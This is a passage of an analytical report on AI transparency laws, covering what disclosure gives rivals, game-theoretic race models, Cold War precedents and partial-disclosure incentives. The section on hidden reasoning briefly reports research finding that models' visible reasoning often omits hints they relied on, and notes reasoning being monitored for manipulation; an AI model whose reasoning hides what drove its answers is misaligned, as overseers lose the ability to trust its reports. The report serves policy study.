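When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, it said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It published charts showing that more of this training improved the models, but it kept the details of its method secret. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. The announcement may have convinced DeepSeek that the approach would work. But DeepSeek had already published the main learning method behind R1 in February 2024, so it might have built R1 anyway.

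DeepSeek's paper on R1 disclosed much more, including the main training steps and two approaches that the company had tried without success. Knowing about the failures helps rivals avoid repeating them, which saves money because a failed experiment can cost as much as a successful one.

Tests help a rival mainly by showing it what to improve. If software can grade the answers, the rival can also train its model on similar tasks, rewarding it for each correct answer. To do this, the rival needs the tasks themselves or enough detail to write its own.

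Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) showed how valuable a model's visible reasoning can be for training other models. They trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, along with a Google model's reasoning and answers, in 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the researchers also made it reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 45 percent on the same competition. A company at the frontier would gain less, because its own models can already produce reasoning of similar quality.

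Training details, such as the data mix and the settings for each stage, would save a rival the most work, because developers normally find them through many expensive experiments. But they are of little use to a company that can't afford the chips needed for training.

### The option to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if developers released their code and published their ideas freely. Developers would all have the same algorithms, so they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would be close to the frontier, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

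Bostrom worries most that the leader could no longer pause without being overtaken. Suppose a developer can finish its safety controls only after the rest of the system works, and finishing them takes six months. With an eight-month lead, it can do the work and still be first. If disclosure has cut its lead to four months, it must either skip the work or let a rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safeguard makes the system slower or less capable.

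A larger field is also more likely to include a reckless developer. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. Developers who copy the same code may also copy any flaw in it.

Openness has safety benefits too. Bostrom suggests that people can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because feedback on abilities is more objective. Outside researchers could correct that bias, and they may care more about the public interest than the company's staff. He therefore considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. General openness worries him more because safety researchers already share most of their work, so further openness would mainly speed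 up other work.

The risk from publishing also depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If they are still far off, rivals will probably learn today's methods before then, whatever a company publishes. In that case, a company could be open early and secretive later. But Bostrom points out that such a company can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and making that promise credible is one of the main arguments for openness. Krakovna notes in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people fear leaving such a powerful technology in the hands of a few. AI safety researchers themselves disagree about openness.

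### Who gains from publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Other critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a weakness often leads to a fix.

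Shevlane and Dafoe reply that software is unusually easy to repair. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Physical and social weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to give up master keys. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases.

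Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same reasoning applies to people who use a technology carelessly. It can therefore help to identify which rivals would gain most from a disclosure. These rivals are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A scientific insight helps the strongest of them, computer code helps weaker ones, and a finished model helps those who can't afford to train one.

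Researchers disagree most about how to treat knowledge that rivals would soon have obtained anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a publication does less harm if attackers could discover the same thing on their own, but they reject the excuse that another researcher would have published it. They argue that each researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the risk of openly released models should be judged against what people can already do with existing technology. They found too little research to make that comparison for most kinds of misuse.

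The field-wide question is better for writing a common rule, but the comparison with existing technology is more useful to a company acting alone, because keeping a method secret achieves little if competitors publish it. Espionage also weakens the case for secrecy. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying could make any country's lead in AI short-lived.

### Patent libraries and wartime secrecy

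Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to visit the Patent Office's headquarters or one of a few designated libraries. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, and by 1997 every state had at least one. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, used this expansion to test whether access to technical information leads to more inventions. They compared patenting near each new patent library with patenting near similar libraries in the same state that held other government documents.

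After a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 8 to 20 percent relative to comparison areas. The preferred estimate is 18 percent, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles. It was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to contain specific and useful information. Most of the additional patents used technical words that were new to the area.

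Libraries applied for this role, so the results would be misleading if librarians had applied because they expected a local boom. But to produce these results, they would have had to predict the right year and technologies. An earlier version of the study, by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), found that the effect disappeared once the internet gave everyone access.

Evidence from wartime secrecy supports the same conclusion. During the Second World War, the Patent Office ordered about 11,200 applicants to keep their inventions secret. It lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this difference in duration because the secret inventions were more important than average, so simply comparing them with other inventions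 would be misleading.

Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same difference among ordinary patents. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions made three to four years later and then faded, so secrecy apparently delayed follow-on work without ending it. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share their inventions. New technical terms from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the secrecy orders ended, which suggests that the orders kept information from the public.

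The wartime orders also stopped inventors from obtaining patents or selling their inventions openly. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10 percent of other new terms. Companies that received many orders became more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Lost profits, rather than lost information, may therefore explain some of the missing inventions.

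Both studies support the claim that detailed technical disclosure helps others to invent, but they don't show that a general safety report would. Unlike a patent, which has to explain how an invention works, a safety report mostly covers what could go wrong.

### When disclosure discourages innovation

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for disclosure. A transparency law requires disclosure without that reward, so it may reduce a company's incentive to make discoveries.

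*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) studied this effect in financial reporting. EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements, but each country can exempt smaller private companies from most of the requirements. The researchers calculated what share of each industry would have to report if companies had the same range of sizes in every country, so that differences between countries came from their exemption thresholds. They compared these shares with surveys of innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

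Requiring another 10 percent of an industry's companies to report was associated with a 5 percent fall in the share of companies that innovated, for example from 40 percent to 38 percent. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall. Some larger companies spent more, perhaps because they learned from the reports which small markets were profitable.

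The researchers also examined Germany, which began seriously enforcing its reporting rules in 2007. Fewer companies then innovated in the areas and industries that the reform affected most. Total local spending fell too, mainly in small markets with only one or two companies.

These results and the patent studies point in opposite directions on how disclosure affects the speed of development. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would give an AI company a year's lead worth $150 million. If a disclosure rule cut the lead to six months and its value to $75 million, the company would not start the project, and its rivals would have nothing to copy. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in theory. He thought a company choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, but a rule forcing everyone to be more open could speed it up or slow it down.

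Still, the European study gives little reason to expect slower frontier development. Industry-wide spending held up, and frontier developers are more like the large companies that expanded than the small ones that stopped innovating. The reports revealed profits and business plans, whereas AI safety laws mostly require information about risks. Breuer and colleagues counted anything new to a company as an innovation, even if competitors already had it, so their main measure provides little evidence about breakthroughs.

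### Hidden reasoning and copied outputs

AI companies have become more secretive about their models' reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning, and said this was partly for competitive advantage. It also wanted to avoid training the reasoning to be suitable for users, so that it could later monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. In May 2025, Anthropic began summarising the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5's full reasoning with summaries.

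These companies had good reason to think rivals would copy what they could see. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately for R1, but that the web pages it used for training contained many answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Google reported the same month that one group had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning.

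The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check most of their evidence. Even if all the claims are true, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copied outputs improved a rival's model. Muennighoff's experiment suggests that even a small number of exchanges can help with some tasks.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes safety research harder. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned using them. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. The researchers could test R1 this way because DeepSeek let everyone read the model's reasoning.

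The companies accused of copying obtained the outputs by using a product, which they could have done without any transparency law, so these cases are not evidence about legal disclosure duties. None of the laws and voluntary measures described earlier requires a company to show users its model's full reasoning.

### Safety tests as development targets

Developers sometimes make a high score on a test designed to measure danger a goal for their products. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, an improved version of an existing programming test, as part of its work on whether models could become dangerously autonomous. Its GPT-4o model solved 33 percent of the problems. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised scores of about 75 percent when they launched new models.

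The test made it easier to compare progress, but companies would have improved their models' programming anyway because customers pay for it. Companies are most likely to try to raise their models' scores on a safety test when the dangerous ability it measures is also useful. Many customers will pay for a model that is better at biology, but few will pay for one that is better at spreading a virus.

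Evaluators can limit the problem by describing a test without publishing its questions. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge. Withholding questions makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, but it also helps keep the answers out of training data, where they would make the test useless.

### What the laws make public

California, New York and the EU all divide information between the public and a regulator.

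| Rule | Published | What the public version may leave out | Only for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including risk summaries from large developers | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Incident reports; assessments of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework; a short report with each new model | Trade secrets and security details | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
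| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports; technical documentation on request |

The reports California requires on new models contain little that a competitor could use. ZwillGen lists the basic contents as the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. None of these items covers the model's design or training.

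The safety frameworks are more detailed. According to LexBlog, a large developer must explain how it uses national and international standards and industry best practices. It must publish any change to its framework within 30 days. A rival could learn how the company organises its safety work and what would make it delay a release, but this would mostly help the rival write a better framework of its own.

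The EU code asks for more technical information. A company's full report includes a general description of the model's design and training, but it goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. The AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. This summary must name the largest websites the company collected data from, but it can give the amount of text in very broad ranges, the highest of which is anything over 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek voluntarily gave a more precise figure for V3.

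Besides SB 53, California has a law that requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI systems. In December 2025, xAI sued to block that law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A list of data sources could help a rival more than anything SB 53 requires developers to disclose, but the training-data law requires only a high-level summary, and its main purpose isn't to prevent catastrophes.

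A risk summary that reveals an unexpected ability or explains how testers brought it out is the required disclosure most likely to speed up a rival. But the rival could often discover the ability by trying the model, and the developer could redact the method if publishing it would endanger public safety. A competent rival would therefore gain very little from what these laws require companies to publish. ZwillGen notes that a system card, the report many developers already publish with a new model, can satisfy California's requirements. For those developers, the law adds little to what competitors can already read.

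### Reporting to a regulator in confidence

Confidential reports let a regulator see information that would be too useful to rivals or criminals if published. California's risk assessments go to its Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, which should take care not to expose trade secrets.

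A company may also report an accident more honestly if it doesn't expect the accident to appear in the press. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports for others to learn from. California's emergency office must publish anonymous, combined information about AI incidents every year from 2027. Anonymity will be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers, and a report that hides which company had an accident may have to leave out most of what happened.

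If a report stays secret, independent researchers can't find mistakes in it, and other developers can't use it to avoid the same accident. The public can't tell whether officials understood a warning or did anything about it. A small state office may have nobody who can judge a company's claims about a new training method. Sharing more reports with outside experts would help, but each additional reader might leak them.

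Collecting secrets in one place also creates a target. In 2015, the US government revealed that hackers had stolen personnel and background-check records covering about 22 million people. Hackers who broke into an AI regulator might obtain information from several developers at once, so a regulator should avoid collecting training details it doesn't need.

Companies have an incentive to redact too much, since the same label can protect a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. California requires them to keep the unredacted versions for at least five years, as LexBlog notes, and to give reasons for their redactions where they can do so safely. The state can then check later whether the redactions were justified, but it might not discover that a company hid a serious warning until after an accident that the warning could have prevented.

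## Disclosure of who is ahead

If a company reveals that its best unreleased model is six months ahead of everyone else's, its rivals may change their plans even though they have learned nothing about how to build one. One rival might decide that it has lost and go back to careful testing, while another might skip its tests in the hope of catching up. Disclosing who is ahead can therefore raise or lower total risk.

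### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, every team suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

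Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2, and e is 1, the value at which each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices depend on what they know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, a team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins become more dangerous. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose full safety.

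If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win, while a weak one takes more risks.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to the maximum of 1. A laggard that takes no precautions has a score equal to its capability, and the leader can add precautions only until its own score falls to that level.

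| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster if neither knows anything | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this example, publishing both teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens half the time. Otherwise, publication makes the race safer, but not by enough to offset the added danger in the close races.

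The difference grows as skill becomes more important. If µ is 10, the average risk is 1.3 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 9.7 percent when both teams' capabilities are public. With private capabilities, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, whereas with public capabilities the winner is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability.

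Armstrong and colleagues also find that publishing teams' capabilities can reduce the risk when enmity is low and skill matters little. With enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) both at 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. Otherwise, if teams already knew their own capabilities, a rule that made them public would usually increase the risk in this model.

### When the better team can still lose

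In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states whose scores affect their chances without settling the outcome. If one state's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. It plays much the same role as contest sensitivity in Gan's model. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent. When m is 6, it raises the chance to 65 percent, and when m is 20, to 88 percent.

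If publishing capabilities shows that states are far apart, they compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change who wins. If it shows that they are close, they have a reason to cut corners, though how strong a reason depends on m. Solving the model for two states that know they are exactly level gives a safety level of 2/(me), up to the maximum of 1. If e is 0.9, they take no risks when m is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 37 percent when m is 6 and to 11 percent when m is 20.

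In the paper's main example, with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, the calming effect is stronger, and publication lowers the average risk. As luck disappears, the model turns into the earlier one. For two teams with µ of at least 1 + e, public knowledge is then the more dangerous if

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / 3e.

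The first square follows from the risk formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, although the article prints it as a cube. For bitter enemies, the condition always holds in this range. If e is 0.3, it holds only if µ is above about 2.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, for example because the loser tests its own version of the technology. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, because each state benefits less from its own caution. The two models disagree about disclosure because they treat the role of luck differently.

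It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The leading companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, so a small lead has not been decisive so far. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that the top AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, which the earlier model would not predict. But if a company could use its AI to automate its own research, a small lead might become permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and they kept the project secret. If AI follows the same path, publishing capabilities would become less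 useful and more dangerous as the race goes on.

### Racing and pacing

In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, so none can respond to what a rival does. But companies can watch each other, and one might hold back as long as it can see the other doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when such restraint can last without government intervention.

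Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets further ahead than safety knowledge can handle. Past that threshold, both firms face a hazard that can end their profits for good. The hazard stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

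Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind catches up at full speed, while the leader may wait for it. Once they are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed g, so the danger never begins. The effective hazard determines which strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its behaviour alone. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

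| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together. If the hazard is below this limit, racing is worth the danger to them, and no promise to pace would last. The upper limit is the extra growth that a firm gets from its own capability when it races instead of staying at the threshold. If the hazard is above this limit, even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while when it is ahead.

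Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its current profit and racing is worth 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But in one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then races again gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced all along.

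Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later in the race.

Pacing may not be achievable if AI is already well beyond what safety researchers can handle. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level in the race would pause to let safety catch up only if the wait were short enough that racing would have raised their profits by less than about 13 percent.

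### When rivals find out late

A firm can break an agreement to pace without its rival noticing, because it usually has stronger models internally than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that starts racing builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too but never closes the gap.

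If the effective hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. If it is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. If it is between the two and never rises above the upper limit, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Solving the model for a constant hazard, with the same values as before, gives the longest lag pacing can survive.

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing can survive | How much the hidden lead adds to the cheating firm's later profits |
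|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 or more | Any length | No limit |

The units of time are arbitrary, so a lag of 0.61 cannot be converted into months. The last column, which is easier to interpret, compares the firm's profits after its rival has started racing with what they would have been if both had raced from the start. When the hazard is 0.6, the prospect of a 4 percent advantage is enough to break the agreement.

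This is the strongest formal argument for transparency, because it shows how seeing a rival's progress can make restraint worthwhile for companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on models it has not deployed. But they assume that an AI system creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. In practice, internal use can create both, which makes secret racing more tempting and more dangerous.

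This result is compatible with the finding that publication makes close races dangerous. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rival is but can't make their caution depend on the rival's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their rival has sped up and can threaten to speed up in response. Disclosure is more likely to help when companies have already agreed, at least informally, on what they will do with the information.

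An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a reason for caution. It models two firms that can stop developing but can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger grows too large. If detection is very slow, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. But when each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops, somewhat faster detection can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. The equilibrium in which both stop at once then disappears, and it returns only when detection becomes faster still.

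### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in the missile race but believed it was behind. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would back down if they thought they were far behind, but the United States sped up its own programme instead. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with 40 of its own. By 1967, the United States had more than 1,000.

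Bad information helped to start this build-up. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But bad information doesn't explain everything that followed, since the Kennedy administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the missile gap was imaginary. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap while in office, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. He did not want to reveal the flights, so he couldn't use the photographs to calm the public.

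The case also fits the models imperfectly, because they concern states that cut corners on safety to be first with a new technology, while the missile build-up was mostly about how many missiles each side had.

Disclosing a wide gap may not calm a race. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official disclosed that the United States had far more nuclear strength than the Soviet Union. A year later, the Soviet Union was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Historians think Khrushchev did this partly to make up for Soviet nuclear weakness.

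A laggard that fears the leader may gamble rather than give up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state might attack a rival's data centres if it expected the rival to gain a decisive military advantage from superintelligent AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 43 role-playing games about AI, the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and players face no real consequences for starting a war, but they give some reason to doubt that a visible wide gap would be calming. *The IAEA Solution* models bargains in which the leader shares other technology if the laggard agrees not to race. It finds that when the prize is large, such bargains work only if the gap is neither too large nor too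 small.

### Inspection and military secrets

The Soviet Union could have prevented the missile gap by letting Americans count its missiles. Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Refusing made some sense to him, because the Americans would have learned how weak the Soviet Union was and where it kept its few missiles.

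*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection meets both conditions, and often none does. The paper's cases include the superpowers in the Cold War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors spent much of the 1990s looking for banned weapons in Iraq, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government that expects inspections to be used for spying may refuse them even when it has no banned weapons.

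The severity of the problem depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) focuses on two features. Inspectors need to see less if they can easily tell military uses from civilian ones, but they will see more than they need to if the technology is integrated into the wider economy or armed forces.

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check for one without learning much else. They also argue that states would rather hold back together than race, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. In an example adapted from their paper, holding back together is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together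 1 and holding back alone 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is above one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead, that chance would have to be above one in two. States would therefore need to reveal more to each other if the gain from racing alone were larger.

Frontier AI currently seems integrated into the wider economy. Companies train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips they use to answer customers' questions, often in the same data centres. An inspector could measure a site's electricity use or count its chips without learning many secrets, but could not tell from either whether the chips were training a new model or serving an old one. Examining what the computers were running could settle that, but might also expose the model's design or customers' data. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a compromise in which chips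 regularly save a record of the model they are training, so that a developer could later prove what it had done without giving inspectors free access.

### When only one side discloses

Most arguments for transparency assume that every developer discloses. A law that covers only some developers, or a single company's promise to disclose, gives the others information without requiring them to disclose anything in return.

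Armstrong and his co-authors don't consider the case where only one team discloses its capability, but the result can be calculated from their assumptions. Suppose again that there are two teams, with µ at 2 and e at 1, and that one of them has a capability of 1.5. Averaged over the capabilities its rival might have, the probability of disaster is 22 percent if neither team discloses, 44 percent if both do, and about 55 percent if only this team does. The order is the same if the team's capability is 1.2 or 2. A rival that knows the team's capability can work out how much of its own safety it must give up to win. The team can protect itself only by cutting its safety by an unpredictable amount, from nothing to more than half. Disclosing alone halves the team's expected payoff, so it would be unlikely to do so voluntarily.

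This is an extreme case, in which the teams are bitter enemies and luck plays no part. If luck played a larger part, knowing the other team's capability would be worth less. But the case shows that the effects of disclosure by one side do not always fall between those of secrecy and openness.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, disclosure by one firm does less harm, but it may achieve nothing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, so pacing can last only if firms can hide their progress for no longer than 0.61, but each can hide it for 0.8. If one firm opens its laboratory to outsiders, it can no longer cheat unnoticed. Its rival still can, so the firms race as before. Disclosure by one firm is enough only if the other's progress was already visible.

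Countries have both displayed and hidden their technological capabilities. The Soviet Union displayed its own by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States, which had a satellite programme but had not treated it as urgent, launched its first satellite less than four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before disclosing them in 1993. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this secrecy kept South Africa's rivals from starting programmes of their own. It is hard to know what those rivals would have done otherwise, and most of South Africa's neighbours had little chance of building a bomb.

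American state laws reveal little to rivals about who is ahead, because the summaries of internal risks that developers send to California and New York are not public. Keeping the summaries private avoids alarming a developer that would otherwise learn it is slightly behind, but it also means they can't reassure a developer that everyone else is keeping to an agreed pace. An outside evaluator could provide that reassurance by reporting only whether a developer had broken the agreement, not how capable its models were. The evaluator would need access to every developer in the agreement, including any abroad.

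## Disclosure of some risks and not others

A transparency rule that covers every developer may still cover only part of what each one does. For example, a company may have to publish its tests of a new model but not how well it monitors the models its own staff use. It may then move effort from safety work it doesn't have to disclose to work it does, or stop looking for problems it would have to report. People who read its disclosures may also trust the company more than its full record justifies.

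### Two safety tasks, one of them visible

Suppose a company has ten safety staff and two tasks, testing models before release and monitoring models used inside the company. Each task needs ten people to remove all the risk it addresses. With fewer, the remaining risk is the square of the number of people missing, so a task with five people leaves a risk of 25. A new rule then requires the company to publish its release tests, and customers start comparing them with competitors' tests.

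| Company's response | Staff on release testing | Staff on internal monitoring | Risk from released models | Risk from internal models | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no rule) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Moves three people | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Moves one person and hires two | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The rule backfires if the company only moves existing staff. If it also hires, losing one person from internal monitoring only partly offsets the benefit. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the published results are the same in both cases.

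The general argument comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer who can measure only one of a worker's two tasks decides how strongly to reward it. In simplified notation, a reward is worthwhile only if

v > kh,

where v is the value of one more unit of visible work, h is the value of a unit of hidden work, and k is the amount of hidden work lost for each unit of visible work gained. In the table, k is 1 when the company only moves people and a third when it also hires. If the tasks support each other, perhaps because the same software helps with both, k is negative and rewarding the visible task increases the hidden work too.

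Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When the hidden task is essential and competes directly with the visible one, it can be best not to reward the visible one. The argument assumes that people do some of the hidden work without a reward. If a company would do no internal monitoring anyway, a rule about release tests can't reduce it.

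Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the visible and hidden tasks to different people. An AI company could have a separate team for internal monitoring, though this would help only if managers could not cut that team's budget to improve the published results.

### Report cards for heart surgery

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that partial disclosure changes behaviour. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar reports that November. Surgeons usually know more about a patient than the state's adjustment accounts for, so they can improve their published record by turning away the riskiest patients.

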